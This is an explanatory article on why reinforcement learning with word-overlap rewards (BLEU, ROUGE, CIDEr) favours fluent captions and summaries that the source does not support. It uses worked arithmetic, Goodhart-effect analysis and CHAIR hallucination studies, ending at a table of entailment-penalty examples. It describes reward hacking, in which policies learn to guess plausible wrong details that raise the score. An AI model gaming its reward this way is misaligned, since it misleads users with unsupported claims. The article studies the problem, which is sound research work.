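# Why rewards for word overlap favour fluent text that the source does not support

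## Overlap scores, rewards and entailment

A text generator is a program that responds to an input by writing text, such as a caption for a photograph, a summary of a news article or an answer to a question. Developers usually train it first on human-written examples. Since about 2015, many have added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the program writes its own text, receives a numerical score (the reward) and shifts towards text that scores highly. One easy way to compute the reward is to count the words and phrases that the text shares with a human-written example. But a sentence can share nearly all its words with the example and still make a claim that the photograph or article does not support.

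Suppose a photograph shows a woman playing a violin on a stage. The photograph is the *source*, which the caption must be true to. In other tasks the source is an article, a video or a set of retrieved documents. The *reference* is a model answer written by a person, here "a woman is playing a violin on a stage". The *output* is the sentence the generator produces. An output is *faithful* if the source supports it, even if the source itself is wrong.

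An overlap score is computed from the output and the reference, without the source. When the source is a photograph, the score depends on it only through the reference, which a person wrote after looking at the photograph.

### BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr

Researchers invented these scores to save labour. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation at one large summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. All three scores count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, "a violin" is a 2-gram, or bigram.

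BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It rests on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{n-grams of the output that match a reference, after clipping}}{\text{all n-grams of the output}}$$

Clipping means that a repeated word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference. Without it, the output "the the the" would have perfect one-word precision against any reference containing "the". The usual version takes the geometric mean of the precisions for one to four words and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP, because a very short output could otherwise reach high precision by risking little:

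$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* the length of the closest reference. People normally computed BLEU over a whole test set of translations, where it correlates well with human judgment. But a reward has to score single outputs, and *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) reports that the correlation is poor on single sentences. An output without a matching four-word run also makes the whole product zero, so *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses BLEU as a reward for present-day language models, applies smoothing to keep such scores above zero.

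ROUGE is Lin's family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-N turns the fraction round and measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output recovers:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the output}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L drops the fixed *n* and looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. With a reference of *m* words and an output of *n* words, recall is R = LCS/*m* and precision is P = LCS/*n*. ROUGE-L combines the two:

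$$F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally and the formula reduces to 2·LCS/(*m* + *n*). A very large β makes the score depend almost entirely on recall, and the summarization contests used that setting. Lin illustrates the effect of word order with the reference "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each recover one of its three bigrams, so their ROUGE-2 scores are equal although the second output reverses who did the killing. The first output has the higher ROUGE-L score, 0.75 against 0.5, but the reversed sentence still gets half the maximum score.

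CIDEr, the work of Vedantam and colleagues, is for image captions and assumes many references per image. It weights each n-gram by its rarity. For an n-gram *k* in a sentence *s*, the weight is

$$g_k(s) = (\text{share of } k \text{ among the n-grams of } s)\times \log\frac{\text{number of images in the collection}}{\text{number of images whose references contain } k}$$

In a collection of 1,000 images, a word that occurs in the references of 500 gets a factor of log 2, about 0.7. A word that occurs for only 10 images gets log 100, about 4.6. The weights of all n-grams of one length form a vector **g**ⁿ for each sentence, and CIDEr takes the cosine between the output's vector and that of each of the *m* references, averages over the references, and then averages over lengths one to four:

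$$\text{CIDEr}(y) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathbf{g}^n(y)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert\mathbf{g}^n(y)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

Vedantam and colleagues expected people to game the score, so the same paper offers CIDEr-D, a version designed to be harder to game. It stops merging different forms of a word, penalizes outputs whose length differs from the reference's, and clips the counts of repeated n-grams. It also multiplies the score by 10, so published CIDEr figures, usually printed as percentages, can exceed 100.

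The original evidence that CIDEr and ROUGE track human judgment concerns resemblance to a reference text. To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues asked people which of two candidate sentences was more similar to a reference sentence, without showing them the image. When one candidate described the right image and the other a randomly chosen different one, every score tested agreed with the judges at least 97% of the time on their main set of photographs. When both candidates were machine-written captions of the same image, agreement fell to 72% for CIDEr and 64% for BLEU, where chance would give 50%. Lin also checked ROUGE against human ratings of how much of a human-written summary an output covered. These results are good evidence that the scores can detect a caption for the wrong picture, but much weaker evidence that they can detect one wrong detail in an otherwise apt sentence.

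### From score to reward

The standard way to train a generator is to have it predict the next word of the reference. Write *x* for the source and *y\** for the reference, with words *y\**₁, *y\**₂ and so on. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$L_{\text{XE}} = -\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},x)$$

which is small when the model gives each reference word a high probability. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out two complaints about this. In training the model always continues a correct human text, while in use it continues its own words, mistakes included, so errors pile up. They called this exposure bias. The other complaint was that the loss grades one word at a time, whereas researchers were judging the finished systems by whole-sentence scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues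 (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, later added that the word-by-word loss does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. Counting exact word matches has much the same defect.

The obvious remedy was to train on the score itself. Ordinary training can't do this, because it relies on small changes in the model's parameters producing small changes in the loss. With an overlap score, a small parameter change shifts the word probabilities slightly but usually leaves the chosen words, and so the score, unchanged. When a word does change, the score jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it uses only the value of the score. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that between 2015 and 2018 researchers applied it with overlap rewards to machine translation,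 image and video captioning, and summarization.

In this setting the generator goes by the name *policy*. The clearest version of the training step comes from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*:

1. The policy samples a sentence *y*, drawing each word at random according to its current probabilities.
2. The overlap score of *y* against the references becomes the reward *r*(*y*).
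3. The policy also writes the caption it would produce in normal use, taking the likeliest word each time. The score of that caption is the baseline *b*.
4. If *r*(*y*) is above *b*, the update makes the words of *y* more probable. If it is below, the update makes them less probable.

As a formula, the gradient of the reinforcement loss, which training follows downhill, is approximately

$$\nabla L_{\text{RL}} \approx -(r(y)-b)\,\nabla \log p(y\mid x)$$

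Suppose the sampled sentence scores 0.9 and the baseline caption 0.7, a difference of 0.2. At one position, the policy gave "stage" a probability of 0.3 and "street" a probability of 0.5, and it drew "stage". The step raises the model's internal score for "stage" in proportion to 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 and lowers the one for "street" in proportion to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the sampled sentence had scored 0.5, the step would lower "stage" and raise "street" by the same amounts.

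Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate from a single sample much less noisy without biasing it. Averaged over all sentences the policy might write, the baseline's contribution is *b* times the gradient of the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

The policy conditions on the source *x*, here an image, but the reward *r*(*y*) depends only on the output and the references, so it does not directly measure whether the source supports the output. The same number, *r*(*y*) − *b*, also multiplies the update for every word in the sentence. If one word is wrong but the sentence still scores above the baseline, the update makes the wrong word more probable along with the rest. Rennie and colleagues tried baselines that vary from word to word, without significant gain.

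With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, a randomly initialized policy would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding, so Ranzato and colleagues started from a model already trained to predict the next word, and later work did the same. The model is therefore already fluent when reward training begins, and the reward selects among sentences that mostly read well.

### Keeping the policy in check

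An overlap score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people want. Goodhart's law, as Gehrmann states it, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is an instance of this in training, where the policy learns to raise the reward without serving its purpose. In Gehrmann's examples from the years of overlap rewards, policies produced non-fluent text with high scores, and the first countermeasures were aimed at that symptom.

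The *mixed loss* keeps some imitation of the references in the training objective. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, wrote it as

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{XE}}$$

where γ sets the balance. They reasoned that it is possible to raise ROUGE without making a summary more readable or relevant, and that a next-word objective captures readability better.

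A *KL penalty* charges the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Stiennon and colleagues, whose reward came from a model of human preferences, subtracted it from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{policy}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

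An output that has become ten times likelier under the policy than it was at the start incurs a penalty of β × log 10, or about 2.3β. The term encourages variety and keeps outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Neither device checks the output against the source, so a fluent sentence with a wrong detail incurs almost no penalty from either if the starting model already gave that kind of sentence a reasonable probability.

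GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and changes where the baseline comes from. The policy samples a group of outputs for one prompt, and each output's advantage (the multiplier in its update) is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO gives four outputs with rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Rewards of 0.29, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 give the same advantages, so a trivial difference in overlap can produce as large an update as a substantial one. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods, because an output's advantage depends entirely on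 how its reward compares with the others in its group.

*Best-of-N selection* generates N outputs, rates them with a scorer and keeps the highest-rated one, without any training. Like training on the scorer's ratings, it favours outputs that the scorer overrates, and a larger N gives more chances of finding one. An overlap score can serve as the scorer only where a reference exists, and one rarely does once a system is in use.

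### Entailment

What overlap lacks is a notion of one sentence following from another. Entailment is the relation in which one text, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true or almost certainly true. Take as premise "a woman is playing a violin on a stage":

- "A woman is playing an instrument" is an *entailment*.
- "The stage is empty" is a *contradiction*.
- "A woman is playing a violin at her sister's wedding" is *neutral*. It may be so, but the premise does not establish it.

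Contradictory and neutral hypotheses are both *unentailed*, and they matter equally for faithfulness. If a summary mentions a wedding that isn't in the article, the wedding is invented, even if nothing in the article rules it out.

Entailment has a direction. The premise above entails "a woman is playing a violin", but that shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, since she might be in her kitchen. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, made this the centre of their objection to overlap rewards, whose matching they called undirected. The two violin sentences show what they meant. Let each serve in turn as the output, with the other as the only reference:

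| Output | Reference | Does the reference entail the output? | ROUGE-1 (recall) | ROUGE-L (β = 1) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a woman is playing a violin | a woman is playing a violin on a stage | Yes | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| a woman is playing a violin on a stage | a woman is playing a violin | No | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

ROUGE-L with equal weights gives the same score in both directions, as does the cosine inside CIDEr. BLEU differs by 0.02, because the brevity penalty on the short output nearly offsets the lower precision of the long one. ROUGE-1 does depend on direction, but in the wrong way for this purpose. It gives full marks to the output that adds an unsupported stage, because recall does not penalise additions.

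An *entailment checker*, or natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that estimates the probability of each of the three relations between a premise and a hypothesis. Pasunuru and Bansal trained theirs on a large collection of sentence pairs from the image-caption domain and reported 92% accuracy in that domain. The source in their task was a video, which a text classifier cannot read, so they used the reference caption as the premise.

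What an entailment check measures depends on whether the premise is the source or the reference summary. For example, an article might report that a company cut 300 jobs in Leeds, with the reference summary "the company cut jobs after a poor year". The output "the company cut jobs in Leeds" is faithful to the article, but the reference does not entail it. If the summary's writer knew about the poor year from elsewhere and the article never mentions it, an output that repeats it passes a check against the reference but fails one against the source.

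## A worked example: when a wrong word outscores a true sentence

A video shows a man playing basketball, and its only reference caption is "a man is playing basketball". Pasunuru and Bansal used this case to argue that an overlap score stays high when one critical word is wrong. The caption "a man is playing football" describes a different event but differs from the reference only in its last word. The table compares this caption with two that are true but less specific.

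| Output | True? | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man is playing football | No | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| a man is playing a sport | Yes | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| a man is playing | Yes | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

All three captions match the reference only in the run "a man is playing", so the numerators are the same in each row and only the denominators and the brevity penalty differ. For the football caption, the four precisions multiply to 1/5, and the fourth root of that is 0.67. "A sport" adds two unmatched words (the reference has only one "a", so clipping excludes the second), and the product drops to 1/15. The shortest caption has perfect precision, and the brevity penalty lowers its score to e^(1−5/4) = 0.78. ROUGE-L gives the same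 order, with 8/9 for the shortest caption, 8/10 for the football caption and 8/11 for the "a sport" caption.

The false caption therefore scores higher than one true caption and lower than the other. "A sport" is true of basketball, but that doesn't raise either score. The caption with "a sport" scores lower than the one with "football" only because it is one word longer.

### Guess or hedge

The policy writes its caption from the video, without seeing the reference. Suppose the video makes it clear that the man is playing some sport, and the policy has a probability *p* of naming the right one. A right guess has a BLEU score of 1 and a wrong one 0.67, so the expected score of guessing is 0.67 + 0.33*p*. This is higher than the 0.51 for "a sport" even if *p* is zero, and higher than the 0.78 for "a man is playing" if *p* is above about one third. Under ROUGE-L, the expected score of guessing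 is 0.80 + 0.20*p*, which is higher than the score for "a sport" for any *p*, but higher than the score for "a man is playing" only if *p* is above 0.44. At 40% confidence, guessing therefore has the higher expected score under BLEU, while leaving the sport out has the higher score under ROUGE-L.

In general, guessing pays when

$$p > \frac{H-W}{R-W}$$

where *R* is the score of a right guess, *W* that of a wrong guess and *H* that of the hedge. Here is the threshold against the hedge "a man is playing" for several scores, with *R* = 1 throughout:

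| Score | Wrong guess (*W*) | "a man is playing" (*H*) | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (recall) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| CIDEr's cosine, single words only | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| BLEU without the brevity penalty | 0.67 | 1.00 | never |

Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on how heavily the metric penalises a missing word compared with a wrong one. Pure recall penalises both equally, so a guess can only raise the score. Pure precision doesn't penalise a missing word, so leaving the word out is always the better choice, and guessing becomes worthwhile under BLEU only because of the brevity penalty. The CIDEr row assumes a weight of 0.7 for each of the four common words and 4.6 for the name of a sport. Weighting by rarity means that a wrong noun lowers the score a lot, but the right one raises it so much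 that the threshold for guessing ends up lower than BLEU's.

The chance of being right that makes a guess worthwhile also depends on the reference's length. If the doubtful word comes last in a reference of *n* words, a wrong guess has a BLEU score of ((*n* − 4)/*n*)^(1/4), and dropping the word gives e^(−1/(*n*−1)). With ten words these scores are 0.880 and 0.895, so guessing raises the expected score when the guess has more than a 12% chance of being right. With twenty words, this threshold falls to 6%. The ROUGE-L threshold, (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), instead rises toward one half as the reference gets longer. The wrong word's position also has a large effect on BLEU. Moving it from last to fifth in a ten-word sentence increases the number of 4-grams it spoils from one to four and lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.66.

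Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula above, *H* and *W* are then both zero, so guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above zero. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which moves the threshold to *t*. The entailment penalty in Pasunuru and Bansal's captioning reward also raises the threshold by penalizing wrong guesses. Overlap scoring can be worse than the tests Kalai and colleagues criticize, because "a sport" scores below a wrong answer rather than the same.

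Overlap does not always reward specific claims, though. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) say that it rewards generic text in long video descriptions. Both can be true, because a vague phrase scores well when the people who wrote the references tended to use the same vague words. If one of several references reads "a man is playing a sport", for example, that exact caption gets full marks.

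Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022), in *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, measured how far the pattern holds outside toy sentences. They collected 939 sentence pairs that each differ in one respect, most of them from a dataset in which people had rated how related the two sentences are, and put the human and automatic scores on a common scale. Where one noun replaced another of the same kind, as football replaces basketball, BLEU averaged 0.775 and people 0.628. Where one noun was more general than the other, BLEU averaged 0.72 and people 0.863. BLEU therefore ranked the two kinds of change in the opposite order from people. It also averaged only 0.645 on pairs that differed by an added or omitted modifier, against 0.86 from people, which suggests that leaving out details to avoid errors may be rewarded less in real sentences than in the basketball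 case. Because the human ratings measure relatedness rather than truth, people may well have rated contradictory sentences as closely related, so if anything the gap in faithfulness is probably wider than these figures.

### A dropped negation and swapped roles

Word overlap can miss more than wrong nouns. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) gives a pair of sentences about writing a paper in Vancouver that differ only by the word "not". The next table compares that error, and a swap of subject and object, with true paraphrases.

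| Reference | Output | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am not writing my paper in Vancouver | I am writing my paper in Vancouver | No | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| I am not writing my paper in Vancouver | Vancouver is not where I am writing my paper | Yes | 0 | 0.59 |
| a dog is chasing a man | a man is chasing a dog | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| a dog is chasing a man | a man is being chased by a dog | Yes | 0 | 0.43 |

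Without "not", the Vancouver sentence has BLEU precisions of 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 2/4 and a brevity penalty of 0.87. Its ROUGE-L score falls only slightly, because seven of the eight reference words remain in order.

The swap scores zero on BLEU, with precisions of 6/6, 4/5, 1/4 and 0/3 for sequences of one to four words. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) likewise found that BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr all fell notably in an example with changed word order. But the true passive sentence also scores zero on BLEU, and it scores lower than the swap on ROUGE-L. In Zeidler and colleagues' data, sentences with switched roles scored 0.298 on BLEU and 0.6 when judged by people, while active–passive pairs scored 0.108 and 0.976.

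BLEU also penalizes swaps less as the swapped parts get longer. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) points out that BLEU penalizes "A because B" only mildly when the reference is "B because A" and both clauses are long. If each clause has six words and the two share no words, the 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 13/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 6/10, and BLEU is 0.78. ROUGE-L gives 0.46 because it can match only one of the two clauses.

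### What optimization adds

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues accepted in *BLEU* that single sentences can get unfair scores. For example, a fluent translation might lose points for "East Asian economy" because all the references have "economy of East Asia". They argued that these errors cancel out when researchers compare whole systems. When the score serves as a reward, the errors help determine which outputs are favoured.

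Write the score of an output as

$$\text{score} = \text{support} + \text{error}$$

where support is how well the source backs the output, on the same scale as the score, and error is everything else that moves the score. A near-copy with a wrong noun has a large positive error, and a true paraphrase in fresh words has a large negative one. Choosing the highest score favours outputs with high support, but also those with high error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the exact split for the case where the two parts are independent and normally distributed. Measuring each quantity from its average,

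$$\mathbb{E}[\text{support}\mid \text{score}=s] = s\cdot\frac{\text{Var(support)}}{\text{Var(support)}+\text{Var(error)}}$$

Suppose support has a standard deviation of 1 and error has three times the variance of support. The best of 100 samples will score about 5.0 above average, but only about 1.25 of that will come from support.

Overlap scores may be almost useless for telling whether a good modern caption is correct. In a study by Khedia and colleagues, trained annotators accepted or corrected 1,144 video descriptions by six recent models. The researchers then computed BLEU for each description against the approved descriptions of the same clip from other models. A randomly chosen accepted description outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. The corrections kept a median of 93.5% of the original words, so the fault usually lay in a small part of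 the text. Annotators also rejected descriptions for omissions and misread camera movements, so the study tested overall correctness, not just unsupported claims.

Reinforcement learning differs from picking the best of 100 samples because a lucky match on one video need not recur on the next. Over many videos, training reinforces errors that raise the reward on average, such as naming the most common sport whenever the picture is unclear. A single step of the self-critical method from the previous section can reinforce such an error, depending on the policy's usual caption. If that caption for the basketball video is "a man is playing a sport" and the policy samples "football", the reward exceeds the baseline by 0.16 and the update makes "football" more probable. If the usual caption is "a man is playing", the reward falls 0.11 below the baseline and the update makes "football" less probable.

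### Which Goodhart effects apply

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal. Three of them fit overlap rewards well.

The split between support and error is what Gao and colleagues call the *regressional* effect, which no imperfect measure can avoid. By itself it is fairly mild, because they note that under the assumptions of their formula, true quality should still rise with the score, only more slowly. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with large true values, the highest-scoring options get worse as the score rises. That result does not carry over directly to overlap scores, since they have a maximum, which a copy of the reference reaches. However, the policy has no access to the reference,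 so it has to approach that maximum by guessing.

An *extremal* effect arises when optimization moves into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Vedantam and colleagues found that overlap separates captions of the right scene from captions of the wrong one very well. Once training has brought every sample close to the reference, the samples differ only in details, and overlap is a much poorer guide to those. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judgment and smaller ones to supply the reward. The large model's score rose at first, then fell with enough optimization, and they think an extremal effect was mainly responsible. Their rewards were learned models, so the parallel with word counting is only suggestive.

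The *causal* effect seems the most specific to this case. Two people who describe the same video tend to use the same words because both have watched it, so shared words and truth have a common cause. Training rewards the shared words directly, so a policy can raise its score by learning which nouns usually follow "playing", without getting any better at recognizing the game.

An *adversarial* effect, in the main sense, requires an agent that has its own goals and knowingly exploits the measure. The basketball arithmetic doesn't require such an agent, and a captioning model that only becomes more likely to write "football" is not knowingly exploiting the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify "cobra effects" as adversarial, named after the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. In these cases, the incentive itself creates the motive to game the measure. Whether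 a policy in training counts as an adversarial agent is mostly a question of definition, and the causal description describes the same effect.

### Why the result still reads well

Much of the fluency comes from the score itself. A person wrote "a man is playing", so any output that copies those words in order also copies their grammar. Papineni and colleagues say that the longer n-gram matches account for fluency, and they chose a maximum of four words because it agreed best with judges who rated only readability and fluency. Broken grammar therefore lowers the score. "A man playing is football" has no matching 3-gram, so its BLEU score is zero, and its ROUGE-L score is 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the well-formed false caption.

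The KL penalty, like the mixed loss, favours fluent words over ungrammatical ones. If training raises the probability of "football" after "playing" from 0.25 to 0.5, the penalty for that word is β × log 2, or about 0.7β. Raising an ungrammatical word from 0.0001 to 0.5 gives a penalty of about 8.5β. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model.

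Judging from how they work, these terms should remove visibly broken text but leave a plausible wrong noun in place. The experiments on captioning and summarization test this inference. If it is right, people should find the trained models' text about as readable as before, but with details that the source does not support.

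## Captioning trained on CIDEr, and the entailment penalty

Researchers can test part of this in image captioning if they know which objects a photograph contains, by counting the objects a caption names that aren't there. This error is usually called object hallucination. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define hallucination more broadly, as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted absent objects in the captions of several models before and after training with CIDEr as the reward. The reward training made the error more common in most of them.

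### Objects that are not in the picture

Their measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled objects of 80 kinds and written about five captions per image. A program puts every word of a machine-written caption into the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if the photograph has a label for it or if one of the human captions mentions it. CHAIR needs both sources. People often leave objects out of their captions, and the labels cover dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call tables. There is a version per caption and a version per mention:

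$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that name an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all mentions of objects}}$$

One photograph shows a woman on the phone. A model captioned it "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench, so one of the three objects it mentions is wrong and its CHAIRᵢ is 0.33. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which is correct. CIDEr was 0.87 for the caption with the bench and 0.54 for the correct one.

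Rohrbach and colleagues compared five model designs, each in two versions, one trained only to predict the next word and one trained further on CIDEr with the self-critical method. LRCN and FC are older designs. The other three have attention, which lets a model focus on different parts of the image as it writes.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIRₛ before | CHAIRₛ after | CHAIRᵢ before | CHAIRᵢ after |
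|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |

CIDEr rose for every model. The share of captions naming an object absent from the image rose for the three models with attention, most of all for TopDown. TopDown's CHAIRᵢ rose too, so the increase can't come only from captions naming more objects. LRCN barely changed, and FC improved on both measures. These two made the most errors at the start, so perhaps they could improve more by learning to recognize common scenes, but that is a guess.

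The result for Att2In also depends on how the model picks its words. Rohrbach and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial sentences at each step. Beam search reduced hallucination in models trained on next-word prediction, but it raised CHAIRₛ from 10.8% to 12.2% in the CIDEr-trained Att2In. Without beam search, the CIDEr-trained version did no worse than the original version did with beam search. For this model, the harm may come from combining the reward with beam search.

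The invented objects were mostly plausible. On average, they were the sixth word in a nine-word caption, after the earlier words had established the context. Nearly every model invented dining tables most often, frequently after "sitting" or "top", and the word "kitchen" often preceded a sink that wasn't there. Rohrbach and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the next word from text alone. Among variants of TopDown, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that were also likely under the text-only model. That fits the causal effect described in the previous section, in which a policy learns which nouns usually follow a phrase. However, they did not make this comparison before and after CIDEr training, so it explains the general source of hallucinations better than the effect of the reward.

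They hypothesize that CIDEr, used as a reward, doesn't penalize hallucinated objects enough. To test how removing hallucinations affects the score, they blocked TopDown from using any word for an object that was not in the image. For one photograph, which had no cat, the caption changed from "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" to "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it", and CIDEr fell from 69.7 to 52.5. Across all of a model's captions, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of hallucinated objects was between 0.19 and 0.26 for the three models they checked.

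The reward used in the second stage of training also matters. Rohrbach and colleagues included a model trained to make its captions hard to tell from human ones. Compared with its own baseline, CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3 and CHAIRₛ from 10.7% to 8.2%.

CHAIR ignores actions, colours, numbers and anything outside the 80 kinds of object, so a caption could name the wrong sport and still contain no errors by this measure. The true rate of unsupported details is therefore probably higher than these figures.

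### Later models and unfamiliar images

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, trained two models, UpDown (which Rohrbach and colleagues call TopDown-BB) and the newer AoA. They also made a version of each that receives a list of object names from a separate object detector. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, examined larger models pretrained on millions of images with text. They tested these on COCO and on NoCaps, which has many kinds of object that the COCO captions do not cover.

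| Study | Model | Test images | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | CHAIRₛ before | CHAIRₛ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biten and colleagues | UpDown | COCO | 108.4 | 121.5 | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Biten and colleagues | UpDown with object names | COCO | 112.7 | 124.7 | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Biten and colleagues | AoA | COCO | 111.0 | 127.2 | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Biten and colleagues | AoA with object names | COCO | 110.0 | 119.6 | 7.1% | 7.8% |
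| Dai and colleagues | VinVL Base | COCO | 129.3 | 140.4 | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| Dai and colleagues | VinVL Base | NoCaps | 83.1 | 87.5 | 21.2% | 32.1% |
| Dai and colleagues | OFA Large | COCO | 140.5 | 149.5 | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| Dai and colleagues | OFA Large | NoCaps | 103.2 | 113.1 | 10.2% | 12.4% |

Biten and colleagues did not use beam search, so their result for UpDown shows that CIDEr training can increase hallucination without beam search. The evidence for AoA is weak, because CHAIRₛ rose by half a point while CHAIRᵢ fell from 6.2% to 6.1%. The object names made a bigger difference. UpDown with names from the detector hallucinated less after CIDEr training, although AoA with those names still got worse. When they replaced the detector's names with the correct ones, both models improved with CIDEr training, UpDown from 4.5% to 3.5% and AoA from 4.4% to 4.3%.

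This is roughly what the arithmetic of guessing predicts, since a policy that knows what is in the picture has no need to guess.

CIDEr training also increased hallucination on NoCaps. The share of VinVL Base's captions that named an absent object rose from about a fifth to nearly a third, even as its CIDEr score went up. After the training, OFA Large hallucinated less on COCO but more on NoCaps. Dai and colleagues suggest that the trained models take bigger risks to add detail, and that this does more harm where they are less confident. For a photograph of a green bin with a painted face, VinVL originally wrote that the bin had a face painted on it. After CIDEr training, it wrote that the bin had a picture of a dog. The policy is trained only on the kinds of image where its guesses tend to be right, and it may keep guessing as often on images where they don't.

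### Subtracting a penalty when the entailment check fails

Pasunuru and Bansal had proposed a correction in 2017, a year before anyone had measured the problem with CHAIR. Their task was video captioning. They looked at captions that the policy sampled during training, and compared the CIDEr score of each with the checker's estimate of the probability that the reference entails it:

| Sampled caption | CIDEr | Reference | Entailment |
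|---|---|---|---|
| a man and a whale are swimming in a pool | 192.5 | a man and a woman is swimming in the pool | 0.02 |
| a panda is eating some fried | 256.8 | a panda is eating some bamboo | 0.14 |
| a dog is jumping in cucumbers | 126.2 | the dog is jumping in the snow | 0.03 |
| a monkey pulls a woman | 116.4 | a monkey pulls a dogs tail | 0.04 |

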